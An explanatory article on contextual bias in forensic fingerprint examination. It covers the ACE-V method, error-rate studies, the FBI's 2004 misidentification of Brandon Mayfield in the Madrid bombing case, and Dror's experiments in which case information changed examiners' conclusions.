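# Contextual bias in forensic examination and the Brandon Mayfield misidentification

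## How examiners compare fingerprints and where bias can enter

Contextual bias in forensic examination is a shift in an examiner's judgment caused by information that should not affect it, such as the news that a suspect has confessed. Fingerprint examiners are susceptible because they must personally judge whether two images agree closely enough. In the best-documented case, in 2004, the FBI attributed a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) published a review of the error in 2006. One chapter, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*, describes the method the FBI Laboratory used at the time.

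### Latent prints, exemplars and levels of detail

Friction ridges cover the skin of the fingers, and a touch transfers their pattern to a surface in sweat, oil, blood or dirt. A latent print is a fingerprint left unintentionally. It is usually partial and distorted. According to testimony cited in the inspector general's report, the typical latent print is perhaps a fifth of the size of a full fingerprint. An exemplar is a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions, for example when police roll an arrested person's fingers from nail edge to nail edge. The exemplar is nearly always clearer, so when an examiner cannot tell what a smudge in the latent print represents, the exemplar can suggest an answer.

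Examiners sort fingerprint features into three levels. Level 1 is the overall flow of the ridges into loops, whorls and arches. Many people share these patterns, so a match at this level can never identify anyone, though a mismatch can rule a person out. Level 2 covers individual ridges, especially the minutiae (also called points), where a ridge ends or splits. A full fingerprint may contain 75 to 175 minutiae, and examiners rely on them most when comparing prints. Level 3 covers very small features such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. Their appearance changes with pressure, surface and processing, and examiners disagree about how much to rely on them.

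Even minutiae can mislead an examiner. A plastic bag may fold under the finger, a finger may touch twice and leave overlapping impressions, or the developing powder may fill a gap and make a ridge ending look like a split. The examiner has to decide whether each apparent feature comes from the skin or from how the print was left or developed. One check is to look at the neighbouring ridges, which tend to close in and fill the space where a ridge really ends, but not where there is only a gap in the deposit. In a poor latent print, the neighbouring ridges may not be clear enough for this check.

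### The four steps of ACE-V

The FBI and many other laboratories use a four-step method called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

In the analysis, the examiner studies the latent print, notes the usable features and likely distortions, and decides whether the print has enough reliable detail to compare or is of "no value". The examiner is meant to do this before looking at an exemplar. David Ashbaugh, whose textbook the FBI's procedures cited, warned that an examiner who starts from the clear print may see nonexistent details in the "murky unknown ridge structures". But in 2004 the FBI required no written record of the analysis, and several examiners inside and outside the bureau told the inspector general that they moved back and forth between the steps, adjusting their reading of the latent print as they went. Nobody could later tell from the file which features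 an examiner had seen before looking at the exemplar and which only afterward.

An examiner places the two prints side by side, memorizes a small group of distinctive features in one, looks for the same group in the other, and repeats this with further groups. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behavior and cognitive states during fingerprint target group localization*, isolated this task by tracking the eyes of 117 participants as they searched for a marked group in a second print of the same finger. Nearly all looked back and forth repeatedly, which suggests that people can hold only a little of the pattern in mind at once. A few found a similar-looking group in the wrong place and stopped searching for a better one. The participants knew that the right group was present, so the experiment shows how a local mistake can arise but does not measure how often it ends in a wrong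 identification.

In the evaluation step, the examiner reaches a conclusion. "Identification" means that the two prints come from the same finger, "exclusion" means that they come from different fingers, and "inconclusive" means that the examiner can't establish either. In practice, the FBI mostly reserved "inconclusive" for poor exemplars. When the exemplar was good but doubts remained, some FBI examiners went back to the first step and declared the latent print of no value after all.

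The FBI's procedures required "sufficient" agreement in the quantity and clarity of detail for an identification. They set no minimum number of points, although an identification based on fewer than 12 needed a supervisor's approval. Several European countries set minimums ranging from 8 to 16 points, but no validation study supported those figures either. FBI examiners at the time nonetheless reported every identification as absolutely certain.

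A second condition is the one-discrepancy rule, under which a single discrepancy between the prints is enough to exclude a common source and rule out an identification. The professional guidelines defined a discrepancy as a difference that arises because the prints have different sources, not one caused by distortion. This made the rule circular, because examiners compare prints to find out whether their sources differ. In practice, FBI examiners treated the rule as a ban on unexplained differences. To declare an identification, they needed an explanation, such as a double touch, for every difference in appearance. The laboratory had no written criteria for a good explanation, so the rule's strictness depended on the examiner, and one already inclined to believe in a match could satisfy it with a weak explanation. The bureau later changed the standard for exclusion to "sufficient" disagreement.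 According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), critics had objected that the old rule, read literally, forced an exclusion whenever an examiner was merely unsure what had caused a difference.

Verification is a second examination by another qualified examiner. The FBI required it only for identifications, and the second examiner usually knew that the first had made one.

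### Searching a database

When investigators have no suspect, or when the suspect's prints do not match, the examiner runs a computer search. The examiner first marks selected minutiae of the latent print on the screen, recording the position and ridge direction of each. Examiners leave some points out on purpose, because they know from experience which ones help the search. The program looks for similar arrangements among the exemplars on file and returns a list of candidates. At the FBI in 2004, this list contained the 10 or 20 highest-scoring prints from a collection of more than 470 million. The program does not use Level 3 detail or the path a ridge follows between two points, and it does not make an identification. The examiner compares the candidates with the latent print by ACE-V.

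The encoding also records what the examiner saw, at least for the encoded points, before any exemplar could influence the reading.

FBI data suggested that the ranking worked well. In searches that led to an identification, the identified person ranked first more than 80 percent of the time. That figure excludes unsuccessful searches and depends on the FBI's own identifications being correct. Results were worse at a laboratory that slipped test prints of known origin into its ordinary casework. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE) reports that the true source appeared among the top ten results only 41.7 percent of the time.

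The candidate list from a database search contains the most similar prints the program could find, not a random sample of the population. If the true source is not on the list, every candidate comes from the wrong finger. Some may be close non-matches, which are prints from a different person that closely resemble the latent print. A larger database is more likely to contain a close non-match.

### Contextual bias and other sources of error

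Different kinds of examiner error can look alike in the final report. An examiner who lifts a suspect's print from a coffee cup and reports that it came from the murder weapon commits fraud because he knows the report is false, whereas an examiner under contextual bias believes what he reports. The inspector general found no intentional misconduct in the Mayfield error.

Incompetence is a lack of skill or knowledge. A trainee who has never learned to check the neighbouring ridges will mistake every gap in a ridge for a ridge ending, whatever he has heard about the case. Training prevents many such mistakes. Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, found that trained examiners make fewer errors than trainees, and trainees far fewer than novices. They found no comparable protection against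 the influence of context. People have little insight into which facts have swayed them. Good character makes an examiner want to correct for an influence, but he must also notice it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over his response to undo it.

Prejudice is an attitude that an examiner carries from case to case. For example, an examiner who thinks immigrants are prone to crime might accept weaker matches against them. Contextual bias can affect even an examiner who has no feelings about the suspect, as when he learns that the suspect has confessed. The two overlap when the case file reveals the suspect's nationality or religion, because an examiner's prejudice can't affect the comparison until he knows who the suspect is.

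Examiners sometimes change their minds about the same prints for no visible reason, and this random inconsistency is hard to separate from bias. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) describes a retest in which 72 examiners saw 25 pairs of prints for a second time after seven months. They repeated 90 percent of their decisions on pairs from the same source and 85.9 percent on pairs from different sources. If an examiner called a pair inconclusive in March and an identification in October, the change alone is not evidence that anything he heard in between influenced him. Because random inconsistency changes decisions in both directions, an experiment on contextual bias has to show that the biasing information shifted them in one direction by more than inconsistency alone would.

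### Seeing more, or demanding less

Because examiners have no fixed number of points to meet, each works with a decision threshold, the amount of agreement he or she requires before declaring an identification. Researchers use the same idea for other decisions, such as whether a latent print has value. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much information a latent print held from the share of examiners who judged it usable for identification, then measured how readily each examiner made that judgment. Among prints that divided opinion, predictions of individual decisions based on the majority view alone were wrong 19 percent of the time. Adding the examiner's own tendency reduced this to 14 percent. For identifications on pairs from the same finger, the error rate fell less, from 20 percent to 18. Some examiners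 therefore consistently require more evidence than others. The study could not determine why, but it lists skill, tolerance of risk and bias as possible reasons.

Much of what remained was inconsistency, and it clustered near the thresholds. If an examiner has probability $p$ of calling a print usable, the chance that two independent looks give different answers is

$$1-\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]$$

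which comes to 18 percent at $p=0.9$ and 50 percent at $p=0.5$. The observed rate of changed decisions about value followed this curve closely.

Context can therefore change what an examiner perceives or how much agreement she requires for an identification. Suppose she finds nine minutiae in agreement, plus a smear where a tenth might be, and would ordinarily report the comparison as inconclusive. Then she learns that the suspect has confessed. She may now see a ridge ending in the smear, or she may still see only a smear but now consider nine minutiae enough. News of a solid alibi could instead raise her threshold. The confession leads to the same identification in both cases, but a dated record of the features she marked would reveal only the change in perception.

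Thompson and colleagues concluded that examiners are vulnerable to bias both in how they read features and in what they conclude. They expected little effect in clear-cut cases and more in ambiguous ones, which fits the idea that examiners apply a threshold, since a small bias would change a conclusion only when the evidence is already close to that threshold. Ambiguous cases are fairly common. Hicklin and colleagues reanalysed data on pairs of prints chosen to resemble casework. Every examiner reached a definite conclusion on 18 percent of the pairs, and none did on 22 percent. On the other 60 percent, examiners disagreed about whether the prints supported a definite conclusion.

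### How often examiners err without case context

Those data came from the first large accuracy study, which Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, and the FBI published in 2011. The 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, without any information about a suspect or a case. According to the National Institute of Justice, the false positive rate was 0.1 percent and the false negative rate was 7.5 percent. A false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different people's prints that end in an identification. The institute mistakenly describes it as one mistake in every 1,000 identifications, but the share of identifications that are wrong also depends on how many such comparisons examiners make.

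The database has grown a great deal since then. According to the instructions for Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the FBI's collection held 1.28 billion distinct fingers, up from 580 million for the first study, which raised the concern that searches now return candidates more similar to the latent print, making comparisons harder. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that second study, which used exemplars found by searching the FBI's current system. Each of the 156 examiners received 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportion (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). Not all of them finished, and the analysis uses 14,224 responses.

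| Examiner's decision | Same finger (2,830 responses) | Different people (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

False identifications stayed rare despite the larger database, and one participant made most of them. No two examiners made the same false identification, but a second examiner repeated 15 percent of the false exclusions. Leaving out the inconclusive and no-value responses raises the false identification rate to about 0.3 percent and the false exclusion rate to about 6 percent. Roughly 1 in 100 of the study's identifications was wrong, and that share would be lower if fewer of the pairs had come from different people.

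Researchers dispute how well the results of black box studies carry over to casework. Thompson and colleagues consider it a key limitation that participants know they are being tested. Statisticians presenting in CSAFE's *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* went further and argued that flaws in design and analysis probably cause such studies to understate error across forensic disciplines. Routine proficiency tests don't help settle the question, because most participants score 100 percent.

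The averages also obscure how examiners do on the hardest comparisons. Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu analysed a mandatory proficiency test, completed by 125 fingerprint agencies, that happened to include two close non-matches (abstract in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches*, 2020). On one, 17 of 107 agencies (15.9 percent) declared a false identification, and on the other, 27 of 96 did (28.1 percent). These rates are about a hundred times the 0.2 percent for individual examiners, though the figures are not directly comparable because the test had only two such pairs and the answers came from agencies. The agencies made these errors without a confession or a colleague's verdict to influence them.

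## The Mayfield case: what the examiners knew and when

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. The same day, Spanish police searched a stolen van near one of the stations and found a blue plastic bag containing detonators and remnants of explosives. They developed two usable latent prints on the bag and numbered them 17 and 20. The FBI attributed print 17 to Brandon Mayfield. The *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, draws on interviews and documents to reconstruct what the FBI's examiners had learned at each stage.

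### The search and the identification

Interpol sent the FBI Laboratory digital images of 14 latent prints on Saturday 13 March. The examiners learned that the prints came from the Madrid bombings, but nothing else about them. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, called in Terry Green, a supervisor with long experience of computer searches. The first images were low in resolution and had no scale, so Wieners asked for better ones, which arrived the next day. On Monday, Green searched three FBI collections: people arrested for crimes, people fingerprinted for civil purposes such as government employment, and suspected terrorists.

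Green began comparing the candidates with print 17 on 16 March. None from the civil or terrorist files matched, but the fourth of the 20 candidates from the criminal file looked promising. Green asked Wieners to view the two images on the screen, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green then concluded that both prints came from the same finger and, as was usual in the laboratory, did not examine the remaining candidates. Green said he knew only the candidate's FBI number and that the exemplar came from a left index finger. The candidate lists gave no names, and the inspector general found no record suggesting that laboratory staff knew more.

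Green then used the number to look for other exemplars from the same person. The file gave Mayfield's name and recorded that he was arrested for burglary of a car as a teenager in 1985, that the charge was dismissed, and that the Army fingerprinted him in 1989. It contained nothing about his religion, occupation or marriage. Green ordered the original inked cards and felt that they confirmed his conclusion. He also determined that Mayfield had not left any of the other prints from Spain, including print 20 on the same bag.

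John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the identification on 19 March. Some of his colleagues had noticed problems. The upper left part of print 17 contained clear features that nobody could find in Mayfield's exemplars. Wieners told the inspector general that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's view that it came from a separate touch, by someone else or by another part of Mayfield's finger. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and saw dissimilarities, but neither had time to finish. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. The laboratory's report of 20 March did not describe the features that supported the identification, and nobody wrote down the differences or the explanations for them.

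### What the investigators learned

The laboratory's result reached the FBI's Counterterrorism Division shortly after noon on 19 March. A section chief there feared a second wave of attacks and authorized every lawful investigative tool, including 24-hour surveillance. By the end of the day, agents knew that Mayfield was a lawyer, a former soldier and a Muslim, and that his wife was an American citizen born in Egypt. They had found no evidence that he had recently traveled abroad. On 20 March they discovered that he had represented Jeffrey Battle in a child custody dispute. Battle had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. He belonged to the "Portland Seven", most of whom had plotted to fight for the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

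The fingerprint examiners learned these facts over the next few weeks, but they apparently did not receive some information about the print itself. On 16 March, Wieners had asked what surface the print was on and how the Spanish police had developed it. The Counterterrorism Division received the answer on 22 March, but neither Wieners nor Green recalled receiving it, and the inspector general found no copy in the laboratory's files.

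Agents secretly searched Mayfield's home and office and put him under electronic surveillance. As the inspector general's *Investigation, Arrest, and Confinement of Mayfield* explains, they did so under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers terrorism and espionage. On 19 April, a supervisor reported that they had found "no corroborating evidence" linking him to the bombing.

Instead of concluding that the identification might be wrong, the agents used it to explain away the lack of other evidence. One remarked that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer". Their two main theories were that he had gone to Spain under another name or that he had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Europe. In late March, while drafting papers for a possible arrest, they had already written of the "likelihood of false travel documents". When the inspector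 general asked what supported this, FBI officials and prosecutors could offer no evidence that predated the draft except the fingerprint.

### Spain's objection

The Spanish police expressed doubts as early as 22 March, before the FBI had given them Mayfield's exemplars. These first doubts also rested on context, because their other suspects were Moroccans living in Spain and an American lawyer seemed an unlikely addition. Green responded with enlarged images of the two prints, marked with 15 points of agreement.

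Once the Spanish examiners had Mayfield's exemplars, they made their own comparison and gave the result as "negativo" in a written report of 13 April. They used "negative" for both exclusions and inconclusive results, so the FBI could not tell from the report how strongly they disagreed. One Spanish official told the FBI's representative in Madrid that the finding was inconclusive, and the director of the Spanish laboratory told him on 16 April that it was preliminary. The director also gave the reasons for the finding, including a ridge count and the size of a small ridge in the upper left of the print, the area that had worried Wieners from the start.

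By then, the FBI Laboratory had already answered. On 15 April, a counterterrorism supervisor reported that the examiners were "absolutely confident" and would testify in any court. Green and Wieners had re-examined the prints after receiving the Spanish report. Wieners searched the exemplars of all ten of Mayfield's fingers for the details in the upper left, which would have supported the idea that this part came from a separate touch. He did not find them, but he and Green kept that explanation, deciding again that the part came from another person or from part of Mayfield's finger that the inked cards did not show.

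According to the inspector general's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the laboratory should have learned the full basis of the Spanish objection before reaffirming its identification, and it should have given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. The laboratory did neither, and the inspector general blamed its overconfidence in its examiners' skill.

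Wieners met about ten Spanish officials in Madrid on 21 April. Counterterrorism officials, the FBI's Portland office and prosecutors, not the laboratory, had pressed for a meeting. Wieners later said he went to explain the FBI's position and did not expect the Spanish to give their own presentation. He showed them new charts and emphasized Level 3 details such as pores. A Spanish examiner replied that the Spanish had found eight points of similarity but could not match the upper left of the print or the shape of the ridges at the bottom. Wieners gave an explanation for each difference.

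Accounts conflict on how the meeting ended. The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote the next day that the Spanish staff all "seemed satisfied" with the identification. He later told the inspector general that they had been impressed enough to re-examine the print but had not accepted the FBI's conclusion, and that one of them had openly disagreed. Two Spanish officials denied that anyone on their side had expressed agreement. Their director assigned three teams to a new examination.

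### The arrest and the discovery of Daoud

The FBI had planned to approach Mayfield for an interview in late May or June, but on 4 May a reporter asked the FBI's representative in Madrid about an American whose print had turned up in the case. Officials in Portland feared that publicity would cause Mayfield to flee. They did not have enough evidence to charge him, so prosecutors sought a material witness warrant, which allows a court to detain someone whose testimony matters to a criminal case if a subpoena may not secure it. Agents arrested him on 6 May.

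In the affidavit supporting the warrant, an FBI agent described a "100% identification". He acknowledged that Spain's preliminary findings had differed, but wrote that the Spanish police were believed to have "felt satisfied" with the FBI's result after the Madrid meeting. An earlier draft had explicitly mentioned the negative report. The FBI's representative in Madrid objected because Spanish officials had given him the report in confidence, and the final version was vaguer. At a hearing on 17 May, the judge said that, as far as he knew, the Spanish "agreed with the 100 percent identification". The inspector general found the affidavit's wording troubling and concluded that it had apparently misled the judge.

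While the Spanish teams were still working, the FBI also told Spain which answer it wanted. In a memorandum of 4 May, it stated that American courts would not allow Mayfield's detention without an official Spanish report "identifying" the print as his. This was untrue, since he was arrested two days later without one. The inspector general could not establish that the memorandum reached the Spanish examiners, and if it did, it did not persuade them. Around 5 May, the teams reported seven characteristics that appeared to match Mayfield and differences they could not reconcile. The pressure in the upper left was consistent with the rest of the print, which indicated that a single touch had left the whole print.

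It is unclear when the FBI learned of this result. The former director of the Spanish laboratory said he told the FBI's representative on 11 or 12 May, but the representative denied it, and no document shows who was right. On 12 May, the Spanish police asked for a fuller set of Mayfield's inked prints. The representative took the request as a sign that Mayfield remained a candidate. Two days later, according to a Justice Department lawyer's e-mail, the representative said the Spanish had probably realized that their first report was wrong and wanted new prints "to save face". Green examined the new prints for the missing upper-left details, hoping to support the theory of a second touch, but the cards again did not show that part of the finger.

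By about 15 May, Spanish examiners had matched print 17 to the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Investigators had found documents with his name in an apartment where several suspects had blown themselves up on 3 April, and the police had his fingerprints on file from an immigration violation. The examiners counted 14 points of agreement. Daoud's finger also accounted for the upper left of the print, so there was no need to assume a second touch.

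Spain informed the FBI on 19 May. That same day, Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The judge released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, after two weeks in custody, although the prosecutor still maintained that the print was his. The court dismissed the proceeding on 24 May, and the FBI apologized to Mayfield and his family.

### The FBI's changing explanations

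Examiners at the FBI Laboratory disagreed after seeing Daoud's exemplar. Wieners soon believed that the Spanish were right, but he doubted his own objectivity and kept his opinion to himself. Green still thought that the print was Mayfield's. Two other examiners suggested that Mayfield had made the lower part and Daoud the upper part. Wieners brought in Stephen Meagher, a unit chief, because he had no previous involvement. Meagher examined the print on the night of 23 May, under orders to have an answer by morning, and declared it of no value for identification. The FBI thus withdrew its identification of Mayfield without clearing him or accepting Daoud as the source.

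In its *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case*, published the same day as the apology, the FBI wrote that its examiners had gone to Madrid and compared its image of the print with the Spanish one. It blamed the error on an image of "substandard quality". The examiners had not made that comparison. They had returned with better copies of Daoud's exemplars, not a better image of print 17, and laboratory managers had misunderstood what they were told.

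The inspector general rejected image quality as a cause of the misidentification. The digital image had a resolution of more than 1,000 pixels per inch, which met the professional guideline. The FBI first received photographs made from the original negatives on 9 June, so in May it could not have known whether its own image was worse. The inspector general's consultants compared the two and found the photograph modestly clearer, but they saw enough detail in the digital image to avoid the mistake. Green said that the photograph would not have changed his examination. Wieners thought it made the ridges easier to follow into the upper left, but he did not consider the digital image a major factor either. The FBI had stopped blaming image quality by 26 May.

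The laboratory had also claimed that creases and other breaks divided print 17 into areas too small to support an identification. A slide prepared for outside experts marked more than 30 of these breaks. But in June, Meagher identified Daoud as the source of the same print, and two other examiners verified his conclusion. Each of the three charted roughly 20 points of similarity. If the breaks had made the print unsuitable for identification, they should have ruled out identifying Daoud too.

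Some examiners suggested instead that the print was of no value because it could "work with" either man. The inspector general pointed out that this would make the problem much larger, because examiners often have only one suspect's exemplar and cannot tell from the latent print alone whether it would also fit a stranger's finger. The inspector general also did not accept that print 17 fitted both men, because too many of its differences from Mayfield's exemplar lacked a good explanation.

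Wieners and Meagher still maintained that access to the plastic bag would have prevented the error. The inspector general doubted that the bag could have shown whether one hand had left all the prints on it. The examiners also had not treated access as essential at the time. Wieners asked for the original evidence in March without expecting to get it, and he did not ask to see it when he was in Madrid.

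Mayfield sued the government in October 2004. After the inspector general's findings became public, the FBI attributed the arrest to an "extremely unusual confluence of events" (Los Angeles Times, 2006). Mayfield's lawyer, Gerry Spence, called it gross negligence and argued that without the Spanish police his client would probably have been convicted of a capital crime. The government later settled with Mayfield for $2 million.

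### Two official diagnoses

The FBI convened an international panel of seven fingerprint experts, who met on 17 and 18 June 2004. The laboratory recruited five of them, and professional associations chose the other two. The inspector general opened a separate investigation that month and published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* in 2006. Both reviews found that the examiners had applied their method carelessly, but they emphasized different causes.

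| Possible cause | International panel | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Close similarity between the two men's fingers | Not among its primary causes | Major cause |
| Weak separation of analysis from comparison | Primary cause: Green did not complete the analysis before the search | Major cause: circular reasoning, with no record to guard against it |
| Influence of the computer's match | Primary cause | Rejected |
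| Pressure of a high-profile case | Primary cause | Insufficient evidence |
| Later examiners' knowledge of Green's conclusion | Primary cause | Insufficient evidence |
| Overconfidence after the Spanish objection | Not among its primary causes | Major cause |

The inspector general attributed the disagreement mainly to differences in time and information. The panel interviewed three FBI examiners and saw images of the prints, but its members could not take the images away or use them in their individual reports, so they mostly wrote in general terms and did not discuss particular features. When they met, the laboratory had not yet issued its final report identifying Daoud. The inspector general had three expert consultants, many more witnesses and the charts that FBI examiners later made of Daoud's print.

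With those charts, the inspector general could check Green's 15 points against Daoud's finger, which had left the print. Ten matched real features at or near the places Green had marked, and Mayfield's finger happened to have similar features in a similar arrangement. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The inspector general concluded that the resemblance between the two fingers had first misled Green, who then began reading additional features into the latent print because he could see them in the exemplar.

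The inspector general found no systematic study of how often two people share ten points, but in the anecdotal reports cited, nobody had demonstrated more than eight or nine. The size of the FBI's database made such a close non-match easier to find. Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated complaints of wrong identifications. He had seen 25 to 30, and all but one began with a computer search. His experience is weak evidence of the rate of error, since he did not say how many correct identifications began the same way, but it supports the inspector general's concern about close non-matches.

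The examiners had to explain the differences between the prints, not just the resemblance. According to fingerprint literature, a finger that touches a surface twice often leaves crossed or misaligned ridges where the impressions meet. The FBI's examiners could point only to a gap between the upper left and the rest of the print as evidence of a double touch. Green attributed some differences in spacing to slipping or twisting of the finger. But one pair of points was farther apart in the latent print than in Mayfield's exemplar, while another pair, in roughly the same direction, was closer together. The consultants thought that slipping or twisting could not adequately explain both. Each of the examiners' explanations might have been plausible on its own, but the inspector general concluded that they had relied on too many.

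Unlike Green, the consultants knew that Mayfield was the wrong man, which could have made the differences look more obvious to them. The Spanish examiners are better evidence that someone could have seen the problem at the time, because they objected to the upper left of the print a month before they found Daoud. They were not free of context either, since they had doubted from the start that an American was involved.

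The inspector general's argument that terrorism pressure did not influence the identification is weaker. Green had been under the same pressure when he searched at least seven other prints from Spain, and he identified nobody. This shows that pressure alone did not make him declare matches indiscriminately, but it does not rule out an effect on print 17. An examiner afraid of missing a terrorist might lower his decision threshold slightly and still reject every candidate except a close non-match. The inspector general accepted that this could happen in other cases, particularly because the FBI rarely used "inconclusive", which left an examiner with no convenient way to warn investigators about a person he could neither identify nor exclude.

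The panel's claim about the computer has a similar problem. The inspector general saw no sign that Green had excessive faith in the technology, since Mayfield ranked only fourth on the list and Green knew that most searches end without an identification. But one panel member, Gregoire Michaud, described a process that fits both accounts. He thought the unusual similarity of the prints had led Green to expect more matching details, and he called the result "confirmation bias" or a "context effect". On this view, Green's expectation came from the prints themselves and didn't require faith in the computer or information about the suspect.

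The charts could show which features Green had misread, but not whether fear of missing a terrorist had made him less careful. Both reviews relied on people's recollections to assess that, and Massey declined to speak to the inspector general. The inspector general found insufficient evidence on pressure and verification, so the panel's explanation remains possible but unproven.

### Whether Mayfield's religion produced the match

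Mayfield, in his lawsuit, and others alleged that knowledge of his Muslim faith had influenced the fingerprint examination. The dates are strong evidence against this for the original identification. Green reached his conclusion on 16 March, before he knew the candidate's name. Massey verified it on 19 March, when the records available to the examiners showed a name, an old arrest and military fingerprinting. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone at the FBI knew Mayfield's religion until the Portland agents discovered it, after the laboratory had reported its result.

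This account relies partly on Green's memory of what he knew, but the candidate lists and the identification record support it. Green had also searched the file of suspected terrorists himself and reported no match. He undoubtedly knew about the crime, but that context would have been the same for any candidate.

Mayfield's religion may have mattered later, when the Spanish report of 13 April gave the laboratory a reason to reconsider. By then the examiners knew that he was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist, and had associations with other subjects of terrorism investigations. Wieners admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have looked at the identification more skeptically and caught the error.

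Wieners was only speculating about how he and his colleagues would have behaved, but his admission reflected badly on the laboratory, which makes it more credible than a denial would have been. The inspector general concluded that Mayfield's religion and the other facts from the field investigation had likely contributed to the failure to reconsider. The main causes were still the laboratory's confidence in its examiners and the resemblance between the prints. By then the examiners had learned several facts that seemed incriminating, so the inspector general could not separate the effect of Mayfield's religion from that of his legal work and acquaintances.

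The inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the field agents. Some government witnesses acknowledged that religion was a factor in the investigation, but the inspector general judged that the fingerprint had driven it and that the FBI would have used the same tools against a suspect of any faith.

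## Case facts: experiments on whether they change experts' conclusions

Wieners thought the FBI Laboratory might have looked at its identification more skeptically if the suspect had seemed harmless. Experimenters can't test this in the Mayfield case itself, but they can give examiners the same prints with different case facts and see whether their conclusions change. The best-known experiment of this kind used case facts from the Mayfield error.

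### Five experts and the Madrid story

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wanted to know whether examiners would stand by their own fingerprint identifications when given different information about the case. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes how David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would and urged Dror not to waste his time. The two ran the experiment anyway, with the psychologist Ailsa Péron.

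Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at an unspecified time in the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that he or she had identified as a match in a real case in 2000. About five years later, a colleague handed the examiner that pair and said it was the one that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid investigation. None of the five was familiar with Mayfield's print. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

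One examiner again called the pair a match. Three now called it a definite non-match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

The secrecy strengthens the study. The examiners believed they were giving an opinion at work, so they had no reason to be unusually careful or to guess what a researcher hoped to see. Dror compares open testing to watching people drive during a driving test, when they obey every rule. He and his co-authors also compared each examiner's decision with his or her own earlier one, so differences between examiners in how much agreement between prints they require can't explain the result.

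None of the five experts examined an old pair of prints without a story, so the experiment has no control condition. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, count this among its main flaws, along with the tiny sample. A partial substitute comes from two other experts, each with more than 20 years' experience, who examined all five pairs without any context. They made ten identifications in ten decisions, compared with one in five decisions with the Madrid story. But they were different people from the five, and they received the pairs as a request for verification, which in many laboratories means that a colleague has already declared a match.

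Ordinary inconsistency is also unlikely to explain the changes, so the story very probably influenced some of the examiners. In the retest that Luby and colleagues describe, examiners changed 10 percent of their decisions on same-source pairs after seven months. If each of the five examiners had a 10 percent chance of changing, at least four would do so in about one of every 2,000 such experiments. The chance may have been higher here, because five years had passed instead of seven months and the archived pairs may have been harder than average. But even if each examiner had a 50 percent chance of changing, four or more would do so less than one time in five.

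It is much less clear how far other stories would sway examiners, because this one was extreme. It gave them the right answer, that the prints did not match, backed by the FBI's own retraction. They also had reason to distrust any resemblance they saw, since the Madrid print was notorious for resembling the wrong man's. Calling the pair a match would have meant repeating the profession's most embarrassing mistake. Few case files contain anything comparable. Dror and colleagues acknowledged that the context was strong and called for research with subtler ones.

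The story also pushed the examiners only away from identification. Despite the paper's title, none of the five made an erroneous identification. Three made exclusions that were probably erroneous, though nobody knows for certain who left a print in a real case. Mayfield was the victim of an erroneous identification, and examiners may resist a push toward that error more strongly. In the 2025 accuracy study by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, wrong exclusions were far more common than wrong identifications. Examiners who abandoned a match because of the FBI's mistake would therefore not necessarily declare a false one if they heard that a suspect had confessed.

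Four of the five experts Dror and colleagues tested changed their conclusions, and that result is a far better argument than the hypothetical one they used to defend their sample. They argued that if they had tested 50 experts and none of the other 45 had changed, about 10 percent (actually 8 percent) would still have proved susceptible. This doesn't work, because examiners change about that share of their decisions even when nobody gives them contextual information.

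The researchers also said the fifth examiner showed that experts can stay objective under strong pressure. But each examiner received a different pair of prints, so the fifth may simply have had the clearest print.

### Where the 17 percent comes from

Dror and Charlton published a second experiment the same year, using information that examiners might routinely receive. Six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past cases, which they believed were new. They had originally declared four of the pairs matches and four exclusions, and had rated half of each group as difficult. Four of the eight pairs came with a case fact, such as that the suspect had confessed or was in custody. The other four came with only a request for a comparison.

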